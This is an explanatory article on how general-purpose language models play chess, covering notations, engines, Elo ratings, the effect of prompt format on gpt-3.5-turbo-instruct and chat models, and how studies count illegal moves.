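# How well general-purpose language models play chess, Go and other board games

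## The rules, notations, ratings and models involved

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text. That text includes millions of recorded chess games, so general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can produce chess moves as well as letters and computer code. There is now a small field of research on how well such models play, most of it on chess rather than Go or other board games. Researchers usually compare the models with chess engines, which are programs built only to play chess.

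*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) includes the full conversation behind one move. The opening message told the model to act as a professional chess player with the black pieces and gave it three commands: `get_current_board`, `get_legal_moves`, and `make_move` followed by a move. The model first replied `get_current_board`, and a program sent back a diagram of the board in text symbols. The model then replied `get_legal_moves` and received a list of options such as a7a6, d7d5 and e7e5. Finally, it replied `make_move e7e5`, which moves the pawn in front of the black king two squares forward. The program updated the board and passed the turn to White. Such a program, called a harness, supplies the position, extracts the move from the model's text, and determines what happens when the move is illegal or unreadable.

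Researchers favour chess for this kind of test because its rules are exact. A few lines of code can check whether a move is legal, and an engine can grade its quality without a human judge. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) adds that a script can draw fresh puzzles from new games when models may have seen the old ones in training, and can make them harder as models improve. According to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the main attraction of games is that a contest between models gets harder as the contestants improve, unlike a fixed list of exam questions. Epoch AI considers the broader significance of chess low, but defends its *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a set of 100 positions, as a cheap and plausible measure of spatial reasoning and planning.

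### The rules in brief

In chess, each side starts with sixteen pieces on a board of 64 squares. The columns, or files, run from a to h, and the rows, or ranks, run from 1 to 8, so e4 is a square near the middle. A player wins by checkmate, an attack on the opponent's king that no move can stop. A legal move must follow the rules for that piece and must not leave the player's own king under attack. One turn by one side is called a half-move, or ply.

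Three special moves make a chess position harder to record. In castling, the king and rook move together, provided neither has moved before. In an en passant capture, a pawn takes an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares as if it had advanced only one. In promotion, a pawn that reaches the far rank becomes another piece, usually a queen. Some draws also depend on earlier moves. A player may claim a draw when the same position occurs three times, or when each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The arrangement of the pieces therefore doesn't fully determine which moves are legal or whether a player can claim a draw.

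### Four ways of writing chess

In August 2025 two language models, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, met in the final of an exhibition tournament. In the game reprinted in The Spectator's *LLM chess*, o3 played White and moved its king's pawn to e4, Grok 4 replied with a pawn to c5, and o3 then brought out a knight. The table shows the game at that point in the formats used with language models.

| Format | What it records | The example |
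|---|---|---|
| SAN | one move, as people write it | `Nf3` |
| UCI | one move, as engines exchange it | `g1f3` |
| PGN | the game so far | `1. e4 c5 2. Nf3` |
| FEN, before the move | one position | `rnbqkbnr/pp1ppppp/8/2p5/4P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq c6 0 2` |
| FEN, after the move | one position | `rnbqkbnr/pp1ppppp/8/2p5/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2` |

Standard Algebraic Notation (SAN) writes a move as the piece's letter (N for knight, none for a pawn) followed by the square it goes to. An "x" marks a capture, "+" a check, "#" a checkmate, and "O-O" castling on the king's side. SAN leaves out the starting square, so the reader needs the board to know which knight moved. If two knights can reach the same square, SAN adds a letter to tell them apart. The *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994), which the internet newsgroup rec.games.chess wrote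 to let chess programs share games, gives an example in which white knights on c3 and g1 can both reach e2, so the moves are written Nce2 and Nge2. If the knight on c3 can't legally move because it is shielding its king from a bishop, the other knight's move is just Ne2. Writing a move correctly in SAN can therefore require knowing which moves are legal.

UCI notation is named after the Universal Chess Interface, the protocol chess engines use to communicate with other software. It records a move as the start square followed by the end square. The protocol's text, *UCI (=universal chess interface)*, gives e1g1 for White castling kingside and e7e8q for a pawn promoting to a queen. The start square always identifies which piece moves, but the notation doesn't show what kind of piece it is or whether it captures anything.

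Portable Game Notation (PGN) records whole games. A file opens with labelled lines for the event, site, date, round, players, result and sometimes the players' ratings, followed by the moves in SAN. Game collections commonly use PGN, so a language model's training data is likely to include chess in this form. PGN records every move but doesn't show the board, so a reader who wants to know what stands on d5 after forty moves has to replay the game from the start.

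FEN, Forsyth–Edwards Notation, describes a single position in one line of six fields. The first lists the ranks from the eighth down to the first, with capitals for White, lowercase letters for Black, and digits for runs of empty squares, so `2p5` means two empty squares, a black pawn and five more empty squares. The remaining fields give the side to move, the castling still available, the square behind a pawn that has just advanced two squares, the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the number of the current move. FEN therefore records the count needed for the fifty-move rule, but not whether the position has occurred before or how the players reached it. A drawing of the board leaves out more. The one Kolasani and colleagues used, for instance, does not show castling rights.

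Tests combine these formats in different ways. In its chess contests, *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives each model the FEN and all the moves played so far, but no list of legal moves, and requires a reply in SAN. Epoch AI supplies only a FEN and asks for a four-character move such as b1c3. Kolasani and colleagues provide the board and the legal moves on request, withhold the move history, and require UCI.

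### Completion, chat and reasoning models

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, or a few characters of a chess move. Given some text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training runs the network on real text with the next token hidden and adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the true token becomes more probable. To write, a program picks a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. After `1. e4 c5 2.` a model trained on many game records will put high probability on the tokens that spell Nf3, because people usually play that move next. The procedure does not check moves against the rules of chess. Because the choice of token usually involves some chance, the same model can respond differently to the same position.

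A completion model is a language model that continues whatever text it receives and has not yet been trained for conversation, so a tester gets a move by giving it an unfinished game record and reading the move it writes next.

A chat model has had further training on instructions and replies, and it answers as an assistant. The tester can describe the task in ordinary words, as in the exchange above, but the model may add commentary to its answer, so the harness has to extract the move.

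A reasoning model has had further training that teaches it to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In chess, those steps may include candidate moves and the replies to them. Because developers disclose little about their methods, Kolasani and colleagues count a model as reasoning if its developer advertises it as a "reasoning" or "thinking" model. Such models output their working and their final answer as two separate parts. Many have a setting for how much working to write. This setting is part of the test conditions, like the prompt, and test reports put it after the model's name, as in "o3 (low)" or "o3 (medium)".

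All three kinds are general-purpose. Networks of the same basic design that learn from chess data alone are a separate class of player.

### Engines, centipawns and blunders

*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) divides an engine into two parts, an evaluator and a search. The evaluator gives a position a number for how good it is. The search explores moves, the replies to them, and the replies to those replies, then applies the evaluator to the positions it reaches. The engine then works backwards, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. Suppose one move leads to a small advantage whatever the opponent does, while another wins a rook against a careless reply but loses a queen against the correct one. The engine scores the second move by the loss of the queen, so it plays the first. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning skips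 any branch that can no longer change the decision. The principal variation is the line of best play for both sides that the search finds.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on an evaluator that people had written by hand. Modern engines use neural networks for the job. Four of them recur in tests of language models:

- Stockfish combines deep search with a neural evaluator and is the usual referee for the quality of a move.
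- Leela Chess Zero follows AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.
- Komodo Dragon has skill levels from 1 to 25, which makes it a convenient ladder of opponents.
- Maia predicts the move that a human of a given rating would play, which is often not the best one.

Engines state their evaluations in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn. A score of +100 means an advantage worth about one extra pawn. The unit is awkward for grading moves, because a pawn matters a great deal in an even game and hardly at all when one side is a queen ahead. Kolasani and colleagues therefore convert centipawns to a winning chance with a formula from Lichess, a free chess website. In simplified form it reads:

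`Win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))`

An even position gives 50%, an advantage of 100 centipawns about 59%, 300 about 75% and 800 about 95%. A move that lowers this figure by at least 10 percentage points is an inaccuracy, by at least 20 a mistake, and by at least 30 a blunder. Losing 300 centipawns from an even position lowers the percentage by 25 points and counts as a mistake, but the same loss from a lead of 800 lowers it by only about 9 points and gets no label.

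Papers define "inaccuracy", "mistake" and "blunder" differently. Bhaskar and colleagues call any move that loses 10 points or more a "mistake", while Kolasani and colleagues might call the same move an "inaccuracy". The engine's evaluations also depend on its settings, especially how long it searches, so blunder rates are comparable only if they are based on the same cut-offs and the same engine budget.

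### Elo ratings and the scales they live on

An Elo rating summarises playing strength in one number. Its meaning lies in the prediction it makes about a game between two rated players. For a player with rating R, the expected score is:

`E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R)/400))`

A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. For a player rated 200 points above the opponent, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Ten to that power is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 gives an expected score of 76%. With a gap of 400 points, the exponent is −1, and 1/1.1 gives 91%. An expected score differs from the chance of winning because it includes draws. A player who scores 76 points from 100 games could have 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws.

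Testers rate a language model by running the formula in reverse. They have the model play opponents with known ratings, then find the value of R at which the predicted total equals the points the model scored. A model that takes 75% of the points from opponents rated 1000 comes out at about 1191. A model that loses every game has no finite rating by this method, because the formula predicts a score above zero for any rating, however low.

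The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 to every player's rating in a pool would leave its predictions unchanged. Researchers therefore have to choose a reference point for the scale, which is called anchoring. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set their weakest model to 0. Kolasani and colleagues use the scale of Chess.com, a commercial chess site, through the engine Komodo Dragon, whose first level is rated about 250 and each further level about 125 higher. Bhaskar and colleagues use engines of known strength on Lichess. Both the choice of anchor and the margin of error from a small number of games can change a published rating substantially.

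Lichess ratings are a common reference, and a few landmarks help in reading them.

| Player | Lichess rating |
|---|---|
| Lowest rating possible | 400 |
| Beginner | very roughly 800 to 1200 |
| New account before its first game | 1500 |
| Club player | very roughly 1600 to 2000 |
| Median FIDE master | 2470 |
| Median international master | 2560 |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |

The three medians come from Bhaskar and colleagues and apply to blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes for the game. The figures for beginners and club players are rules of thumb because neither group has an official boundary. Grandmaster is the highest title awarded by FIDE, the international chess federation, and 1,899 people held it in October 2026.

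Lichess, Chess.com and FIDE rate separate pools of players, so their ratings are not directly comparable. FIDE, which rates games in official tournaments, requires prospective grandmasters to reach a rating of 2500, while the median grandmaster has a Lichess blitz rating of 2730. On Chess.com, the average rating across some 63 million players was 611 when Kolasani and colleagues checked, and the highest was Magnus Carlsen's 2839. A rating of 1000 is therefore well above average on Chess.com but 500 points below the starting rating on Lichess.

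## How notation and prompt wording change a model's play

A completion model plays chess by continuing an unfinished game record, without any instruction to play. How well it plays depends on details that don't affect a chess engine, such as which moves led to the position or whether the text ends in a space. Chat models receive their input as messages instead, and several newer than the completion model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played far worse.

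### Continuing a game record

Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, described the procedure for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI had released that week. With the model playing Black, a prompt on Carlini's pattern looks like this:

```
[White "Garry Kasparov"]
[WhiteElo "2900"]
[Black "Magnus Carlsen"]
[BlackElo "2800"]
[Result "1/2-1/2"]

1. e4
```

The lines in brackets are an ordinary PGN header, here for an invented game. The model continues with e5, a standard reply. A program extracts that move from the output, plays it on the board and waits for the opponent. It then adds both moves to the record and sends the model the whole text again, which might now end in `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3`. The model doesn't store the position between turns, so it has to work out each move from the full list of moves. Carlini connected such a program to Lichess, where anyone with an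 account could challenge the model.

In this procedure, the model continues the game record the way such records usually continue, without being told to play well. Carlini guessed that this produces good chess because most games that people post online are good. The model's reply to a joke opening called the Bongcloud shows the difference between continuing a record and trying to win. White brings the king out on the second move, which is a terrible idea, and a player who wanted to win would respond by developing the other pieces. The model brought out its own king instead. People who face the Bongcloud usually aren't playing seriously, and they often reply with the same move.

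Carlini found a related effect with Lichess puzzles, positions in which the solver must find an exact sequence of moves. The model solved only about half as many puzzles when Carlini replaced the record of the original game with that of a different legal game ending in the same position. The puzzle file gives only a FEN for each position, so Carlini looked up the original games to give the model their full records. A program constructed the replacement games, often using absurd moves such as giving a queen away to a pawn.

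Carlini offered two explanations. One is that bad moves earlier in a game record make it more likely that weak players produced it, and so that more weak moves will follow. The other is that the strange moves may disrupt whatever the network uses to keep track of the board. *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023), by the computer scientist Mathieu Acher, gives some support to the first explanation. Acher started 73 games with ten random moves and then had the same model play on against Stockfish. The model made an illegal move in only two of them, so it could evidently still follow the board after a bizarre opening. However, Acher didn't measure how good the moves were, because random openings usually left one side with a clear advantage.

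### What the header changes

The header of a game record comes before the moves, so it affects the probability a model assigns to each move. Records that name two players rated above 2800 mostly contain strong moves, which is why many testers label their game as one between champions. Carlini suspected that the ratings mattered little but did not test this.

Acher tested whether changing the game header in the prompt affected the model's play. The original header described a world championship game between Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi, rated 2885 and 2812. The altered one described a tournament in Rennes between "MVL, Magnus" and "Ivanchuk, Ian", two mixed-up names, rated 2737 and 2612. The model's estimated rating was 1742 with the first header and 1752 with the second, a difference too small to be meaningful given the number of games. The experiment therefore found no special effect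 from Carlsen's name. But both headers described elite grandmasters, so it doesn't show how the model would play if the header gave ratings of 900.

The result line may matter more. Both of Acher's headers gave the result as 1-0, a win for White. When the model played Black, it sometimes wrote `1-0` instead of a move, ending the game record with its own loss. Acher checked 48 of these games with Stockfish and found White clearly winning in 44, so the output could be read as a resignation, but it also matched the result already in the header. *Fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, a post from the winter 2023–24 cohort of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, used a result line that always gave the win to the model's side.

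Those experiments also used gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. Asking it to play at 2000 Elo made almost no difference, but it did much better when continuing games between Lichess players rated at least 1800 than games between players rated below 1400. Together with Carlini's puzzles, this suggests that the next move depends more on the quality of the moves already in the record than on a statement about the players' strength.

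### Spaces, symbols and unfinished moves

Tokenization, the division of text into tokens, can disrupt a model's play for reasons unrelated to chess. OpenAI's tokenizer usually attaches a space to the front of the word that follows it, so the model's reply to `1. e4` begins with a space. If the prompt already ends in a space, the model has to reply without one, which rarely happens in ordinary text. Carlini therefore left no space at the end of the prompt.

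This caused trouble when one of Carlini's colleagues castled kingside. The record ended in `30. O-O`, and the model continued it with `-O`, making `O-O-O`, the notation for castling queenside. The model had changed its opponent's move to another legal one instead of proposing its own. No other output in Carlini's games came as close to an invalid move. The fix was to add a trailing space in this one case to mark the end of the opponent's move.

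Acher limited each output to five or six tokens to keep the model from writing past its move. Some outputs then stopped at `gxh8=`, without the letter for the piece that the pawn becomes, and the harness counted them as illegal. A higher limit did not help much, so the limit may not have been the only cause. Other outputs began with text that could plausibly come next in a game file but isn't a move: `{`, which opens a comment in PGN, or `{[%clk`, which starts a clock reading.

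Omitting a symbol can also cause errors. Prince recounts in a blog post that researchers removed the plus signs that mark checks from the input to ChessGPT, a small transformer trained on about 16 million PGN games. In those positions, the model then had a nearly 40% chance of predicting an illegal move. A person can see a check on the board without the plus sign, but every check in ChessGPT's training data carried one, so the network could rely on the symbol instead of working out the attack on the king.

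### The case of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct

Before September 2023, attempts to play chess with OpenAI's models had mostly gone badly. The programmer Grant Slatton (2023) hoped to build a bot of about 1000 Elo from GPT-4, the company's leading chat model. GPT-4 lost badly to an engine that looked only one half-move ahead, even when Slatton described the board to it and had it reason in writing. One reply advised him to keep the prompt close to a bare list of moves instead.

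On 18 September Slatton reported on X that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played at around 1800 Elo when given a prompt that imitated the record of a grandmaster game. The model easily beat Stockfish at level 4 on Lichess and lost respectably at level 5, levels that Slatton rated at 1700 and 2000. Slatton entered Stockfish's moves by hand, so the estimate came from a small number of games, but others soon repeated the result. One user had the model play 150 games against Stockfish and also arrived at about 1800. Slatton also noticed that after a blunder the model could still predict Stockfish's punishing reply, and suggested that a tiny amount of search might raise the rating above 2000.

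Acher then ran a larger test of 878 games on a budget of $100. The opponents included a program that moved at random and Stockfish at several reduced skill levels, with estimated ratings from about 1300 to 2000. The table gives the results against Stockfish, counting every game in which the model made an illegal move as a loss.

| Model | Input | Games | Points | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
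| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | text to continue | 439 | 142 | 1696 |
| gpt-4 | chat messages | 94 | 4.5 | 1305 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | chat messages | 30 | 0 | none |
| text-davinci-003 | text to continue | 52 | 0 | none |

The figure of 1696 includes games at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The model's rating was 1742 at temperature 0, where it almost always writes the most probable token, and 1519 at 0.8. Temperature therefore affected the rating far more than the change of header did. Acher gave about 1750, plus or minus 50, as a reasonable estimate rather than a formal confidence interval, because the ratings of the weakened Stockfish opponents are uncertain.

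Acher concluded that the results were "the first solid evidence" that training for chat makes GPT worse at a well-defined task. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chat training. GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct are different models, and OpenAI had not disclosed how their training data differed. The prompts differed too. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model, received each game as one continuous record with a header, while the chat models received each move as a separate message, after an instruction to play as a top grandmaster. Being a completion model is evidently not enough for reliably legal play, since text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI completion model, received the same kind of record and made illegal moves in all but one of its 73 games.

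### Why the chat models played worse

In November 2024 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight matched 13 language models against Stockfish at its lowest difficulty. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), all the models got the same prompt, which cast them as grandmasters and asked for a move in standard notation. To keep illegal moves from deciding the games, Dynomight restricted the open models, whose weights anyone can download, to legal moves. OpenAI's models got up to ten attempts per move, and if all of them were illegal, the program picked a legal move at random.

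Most of the models still played terribly. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 lost all 50 of its games (Dataconomy, 2024). The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did only slightly better, with or without instruction training, and Qwen 2.5 and Command R also failed. The exception was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which was more than a year old by then.

A forum post about the experiment, *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, lists the blogger's four candidate explanations:

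- Base models, which have learned only to continue text, can play chess if they are large enough, but instruction training destroys the ability.
- OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on more chess games than other models.
- Some transformer architectures suit chess better than others.
- Different types of training data compete, so other material can crowd out chess.

A week later Dynomight published a second round of trials, mainly with GPT-4o, a chat model. Willison (2024), in a note with the same title as Dynomight's post, *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, writes that two changes helped most. One was to include three examples of an unfinished game, each with a valid next move. The other was to have the model repeat the entire game before adding its move, which Dynomight called regurgitation. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, also improved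 play, but giving the model a list of the legal moves made its play worse. With the best prompts, GPT-4o came close to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

Repeating the game plausibly works because it makes a chat reply resemble a game record. The model first writes out `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3.` and then continues its own text, so the new move directly follows a list of moves, much as it would in a completion model. Resending the full record had already helped with ChatGPT in 2023. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes a "magic prompt" that supplied this record before every move, and compares the resulting play to that of a decent club player playing blindfold.

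The post on fine-tuning measured the effect of format more systematically. Its author took positions from several thousand human games and several hundred games between engines or language models, and asked gpt-3.5-turbo for one move in each. Some prompts gave the whole game in a single block of SAN, while others presented it as a conversation in which user and assistant alternated moves. Among the prompts that nearly always drew a well-formed move, the share of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to a little over 25%, compared with at most 0.25% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct with a PGN record. Ending the prompt with a reminder to answer in algebraic notation without commentary greatly improved the results, while adding three sample answers made them much worse. This may be partly because one of the samples, `aRxd3#`, was incorrect SAN for `Raxd3#`. Dynomight's more successful examples paired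 each answer with the game it belonged to.

The author then fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo separately on each prompt format, using the same games. This largely removed the differences between the prompts that present the moves in a single block, but the conversational format remained clearly worse. None of the fine-tuned models made legal moves as reliably as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. With its best prompts, though, the chat model's legal moves were about as good as the completion model's.

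The chat format seems to make chess ability harder to reach, but this evidence counts against the idea that instruction training destroys it. Prompts alone recovered most of the ability in GPT-4o, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct has also had instruction training, as its name indicates. Some ability may still have been lost, since fine-tuning never closed the gap in legal moves.

Training data probably explains much of the difference between OpenAI's models and the others. Willison cites an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper OpenAI published in December 2023, which states that GPT-4's training data included chess games in PGN and that "only games with players of Elo 1800 or higher were included". A model trained on such games would tend to continue any game record with fairly strong moves. If the developers of large open models did not select games this way, that would also explain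 why those models played badly even before instruction training. However, OpenAI has not published a similar statement about gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Someone replying to Slatton suggested another source, a set of chess tests added to OpenAI's public evaluation collection six months earlier.

A reader replying in *Rauno's Shortform* objected that Dynomight had given base models an instruction, whereas testers normally give such models a text to complete. Some of them might have done better with a plain game record, which also weakens the case against the open models. Neither post directly tested the effects of architecture or competition between types of data, and the results can be explained without either.

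### Continuation and reasoning on newer models

In November 2026, ChessBenchLLM, a leaderboard that uses the Lichess Classical rating scale, still listed the old completion model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the best model without reasoning, at 1643. Its chat counterpart, gpt-3.5-turbo, was rated −500, far below the 400 that ChessBenchLLM assigns to a program that moves at random. Several reasoning models had passed 2000 by then.

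Another ranking, the AI Chess Leaderboard, has a Continuation table for models that continue a game and a Reasoning table for models that work out a move in writing first. In April 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the 214 models in the Continuation table with a score of 1810, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the 265 models in the Reasoning table with 1869 (Doroshenko, 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*). The top continuation score came from a model far newer than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and was close to the top reasoning score. The 59-point difference does not measure the effect of the prompt, because the two leaders are different models and each table has its own pool of players.

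### The same position in a different form

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, changed the position itself rather than how the moves were presented, as game records and chat messages do. They asked six language models to evaluate a position in centipawns from White's point of view. They then transformed the position in a way that should keep its value the same or reverse its sign, asked again and compared the two numbers. Each test used 500 pairs of positions, and Stockfish evaluations confirmed that the geometrically transformed pairs were equivalent or nearly so.

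| Change | Correct second answer | Average gap, best to worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-language description instead of FEN | same value | 36 to 476 centipawns |
| Left and right exchanged | same value | 95 to 747 centipawns |
| Colours exchanged and board flipped | opposite sign | 199 to 786 centipawns |

These averages exclude pairs with a refusal or a claim of forced mate. Among the remaining pairs, the share that differed by more than 300 centipawns, about the value of a knight or bishop, ranged from 13% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 41% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

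Rotating the board by 180 degrees caused much more trouble. Hu and colleagues used positions without pawns, because pawns move in only one direction and rotation would change their possible moves. Models evaluated the original and rotated positions within 300 centipawns of each other in at most 10.6% of pairs, and DeepSeek Chat did so in 1.6%. The six models gave no evaluation for a total of 1,367 rotated positions, nearly always wrongly describing the position as illegal or impossible. In 818 cases the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each colour.

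The notation may explain this. A position with a king and a rook on each side, written in FEN as `r3k3/8/8/8/8/8/8/4K2R`, becomes `R2K4/8/8/8/8/8/8/3k3r` after the rotation, which is the same string backwards. In most games White's pieces stay near the bottom of the board, so a FEN usually starts with lowercase letters for Black and ends with capitals for White. The rotation reverses that order, but exchanging left and right preserves it, as does exchanging the colours while flipping the board. Hu and colleagues suspect that the models have learned to read FEN mainly in its usual form. The errors about kings fit this explanation because they concern where the pieces are, not who is winning.

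The rotated positions were also unusual in other ways, but this can't account for most of the failures. Hu and colleagues had made the positions by playing random moves and then deleting all the pawns, so nothing like them occurs in normal play. Yet before the rotation, the models left out only 355 evaluations of the same positions, about a quarter as many as after it. Written reasoning might have helped the models decode the string piece by piece, but five of the six answered without it.

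Replacing the FEN with a description in words changed the models' evaluations least. The description contained the same information: the square of every piece, the side to move, the castling rights and the counters. GPT-5.1's evaluations of the two versions were within 300 centipawns of each other for 97.4% of pairs, and Grok 4.1 Fast's were for 54.2%. Hu and colleagues asked about each version only once, so some of the remaining difference may be variation that would also appear if a model evaluated the same text twice.

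## Illegal moves: how often they occur and why

Published illegal-move rates for language models range from well under 1% to more than 80%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the testers counted and what input they gave the model.

### What testers count

The basic figure is the rate per move, the number of illegal proposals divided by all proposals. Testers also report the share of games that contain at least one illegal proposal. The share of games forfeited also depends on the harness. Some harnesses end the game at the first illegal move, while one public leaderboard allows a single retry before the model loses. In the Dynomight tests that Hackaday describes, OpenAI's models couldn't forfeit at all, because the program eventually moved for them. When a harness allows retries, a rate means little unless the tester says whether it covers only first attempts.

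Suppose a model makes an illegal move with probability p on every turn, whatever happened on the other turns. The chance that it gets through n moves without one is:

`P(clean game) = (1 − p)^n`

At a rate of 1%, a 40-move game stays clean with probability 0.99^40, or about 67%.

| Illegal rate per move | Clean 40-move games | Games without a forfeit, with one retry per move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | over 99.9% |
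| 1% | 67% | 99.6% |
| 5% | 13% | 90% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 67% |

The last column assumes that a retry is no more likely to fail than a first attempt. That is optimistic, since a model that is wrong about where a piece is will probably still be wrong when it retries. Errors can also cluster in a few games, in which case more games will have no illegal moves than the formula predicts.

How a study scores illegal moves can greatly change its results. In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher had GPT-4 play 85 games against a program that moved at random. GPT-4 scored 58.5 points in the 59 games it finished legally, or 99%. Counting the other 26 games as losses lowers the score to 69%. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) graded moves by the centipawns they lost and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. A program that picks at random from the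 legal moves never incurs that penalty, so a language model can score worse than random play just because of its illegal moves.

### Kinds of error and their causes

Most of the errors can occur in the position after `1. e4 c5 2. Nf3 d6 3. Bb5+ Nc6 4. O-O`. White's bishop has given check from b5, Black has blocked with a knight on c6, White has castled, and it is Black's turn.

| Error | Example | What is wrong |
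|---|---|---|
| Moving a piece that is not there | `b8d7` | The knight left b8 one turn earlier |
| Jumping over a piece | `f8h6` | Black's own pawn on g7 blocks the bishop |
| Leaving the king in check | `c6d4` | The knight is pinned: it shields the king on e8 from the bishop |
| Writing an ambiguous move | `Ne2` (in another position) | White knights on c3 and g1 can both go there |
| Writing a malformed move | `12...` | A move number without a move |

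A model may make an illegal move because it lacks the rule, applies the rule to the wrong position, or fails to write its answer in the form the harness requires. The error alone often doesn't reveal the cause. `c6d4` could result from lacking the rule about pins or from losing track of the bishop on b5. `b8d7` looks more like a failure to track the position, because the move was legal one turn earlier.

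Format errors, outputs that would not be legal moves on any board, are the easiest to separate from other illegal moves. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) did this for Pythia, a small open language model, by counting how many outputs would be legal on some board, how many were legal on the actual board, and how many matched the engine's best move.

Models sometimes return no usable answer. Kagi's *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) reports no illegal-move rate for Gemini 1.5 Pro because no version of the prompt got it to output only a move. An outside audit of Epoch AI's puzzle test found that several Claude configurations often used up their token budgets before submitting anything. In the version released in October 2026, the harness prompts a model to continue after a cut-off and to answer immediately when the budget runs out. Content filters still blocked 25 of 14,800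 answers. Epoch AI's score counts both illegal moves and legal but inferior moves as wrong.

### Two counts for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct

The model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct made at most five illegal moves in 8,205 moves, according to a count that circulated in online discussion in 2024. However, *Debunking the Chessboard* found illegal moves in 70 of the model's 439 games against Stockfish, or 16%.

Part of the contradiction is only a change of denominator. The 439 games contained 23,066 moves, about 53 per game, so 70 illegal outputs amount to 0.3% per move. The rest depends on what counts as an illegal move. Acher's list of the 70 outputs breaks down as follows:

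| Output | Number |
|---|---|
| The result `1-0`, or the fragment `1-` | 53 |
| A promotion cut off before the new piece's letter | 6 |
| The start of a comment | 5 |
| A move that the rules forbid | 6 |

Only the last six broke a rule about how pieces move. They make up 0.026% of all moves and affected 1.4% of the games. Five in 8,205 is 0.06%, the same order of magnitude.

A message in Slatton's thread from September 2023 probably describes the same run as the count of 8,205. It reports 180 games and about 8,000 moves, 99.7% of them legal. That implies about 24 illegal outputs rather than five, most likely because the lower count left out resignations and similar text. If so, the results from the two sets of games are consistent, with the model failing to supply a legal move about 0.3% of the time and breaking the rules of movement between 0.03% and 0.06% of the time.

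Acher examined eight real violations by hand, apparently these six and two more from the games with random openings. In three, a pinned piece moved, and in another three, a piece jumped over another piece. In one, a piece captured a pawn of its own colour, and in the last, on move 174, a piece went to a square it couldn't reach.

Stronger play could even raise the measured rate of illegal moves. Against the random mover, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct produced illegal outputs in 16 of 61 games, a larger share than against Stockfish. Thirteen of these were promotions cut off by the token limit, which the model hit more often because it was winning easily and promoting many pawns. The other three were comments.

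GPT-4's errors were different in that nearly all were properly written moves that the position didn't allow. It made illegal moves in 30 of 94 games against Stockfish, or 0.66% of 4,527 moves. Twelve of the 30 illegal moves were king moves, and checking one requires knowing every square that the enemy attacks. Acher's program automatically completed unfinished promotions for GPT-4 but not for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, so the real gap between the models was wider than the difference in their rates. The chat model gpt-3.5-turbo made illegal moves in 28 of its 30 games against Stockfish.

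### Kagi's 1,000 puzzles

The search company Kagi gave ten models the same 1,000 Lichess puzzles in spring 2024. The prompt described the model as a very strong chess engine, gave the position in FEN but no game record, and asked for the best move.

| Model | Solved | Illegal answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.1% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4 | 19.5% | 18.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7.2% | 46.4% |
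| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.8% | 59.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2.3% | 66.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.3% | 68.3% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 1.0% | 70.7% |
| Mistral Large | 0.4% | 81.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.9% | 83.2% |

GPT-4's rate on the puzzles is nearly 28 times its rate per move in Acher's games. Several differences help explain the gap. The games began with familiar opening moves, and the model could work out the position from the moves played. Puzzles start from tactical positions, where checks and pins make many otherwise legal moves illegal. It would therefore be wrong to put 12.7% into the formula above and conclude that GPT-4o could finish fewer than one game in 200.

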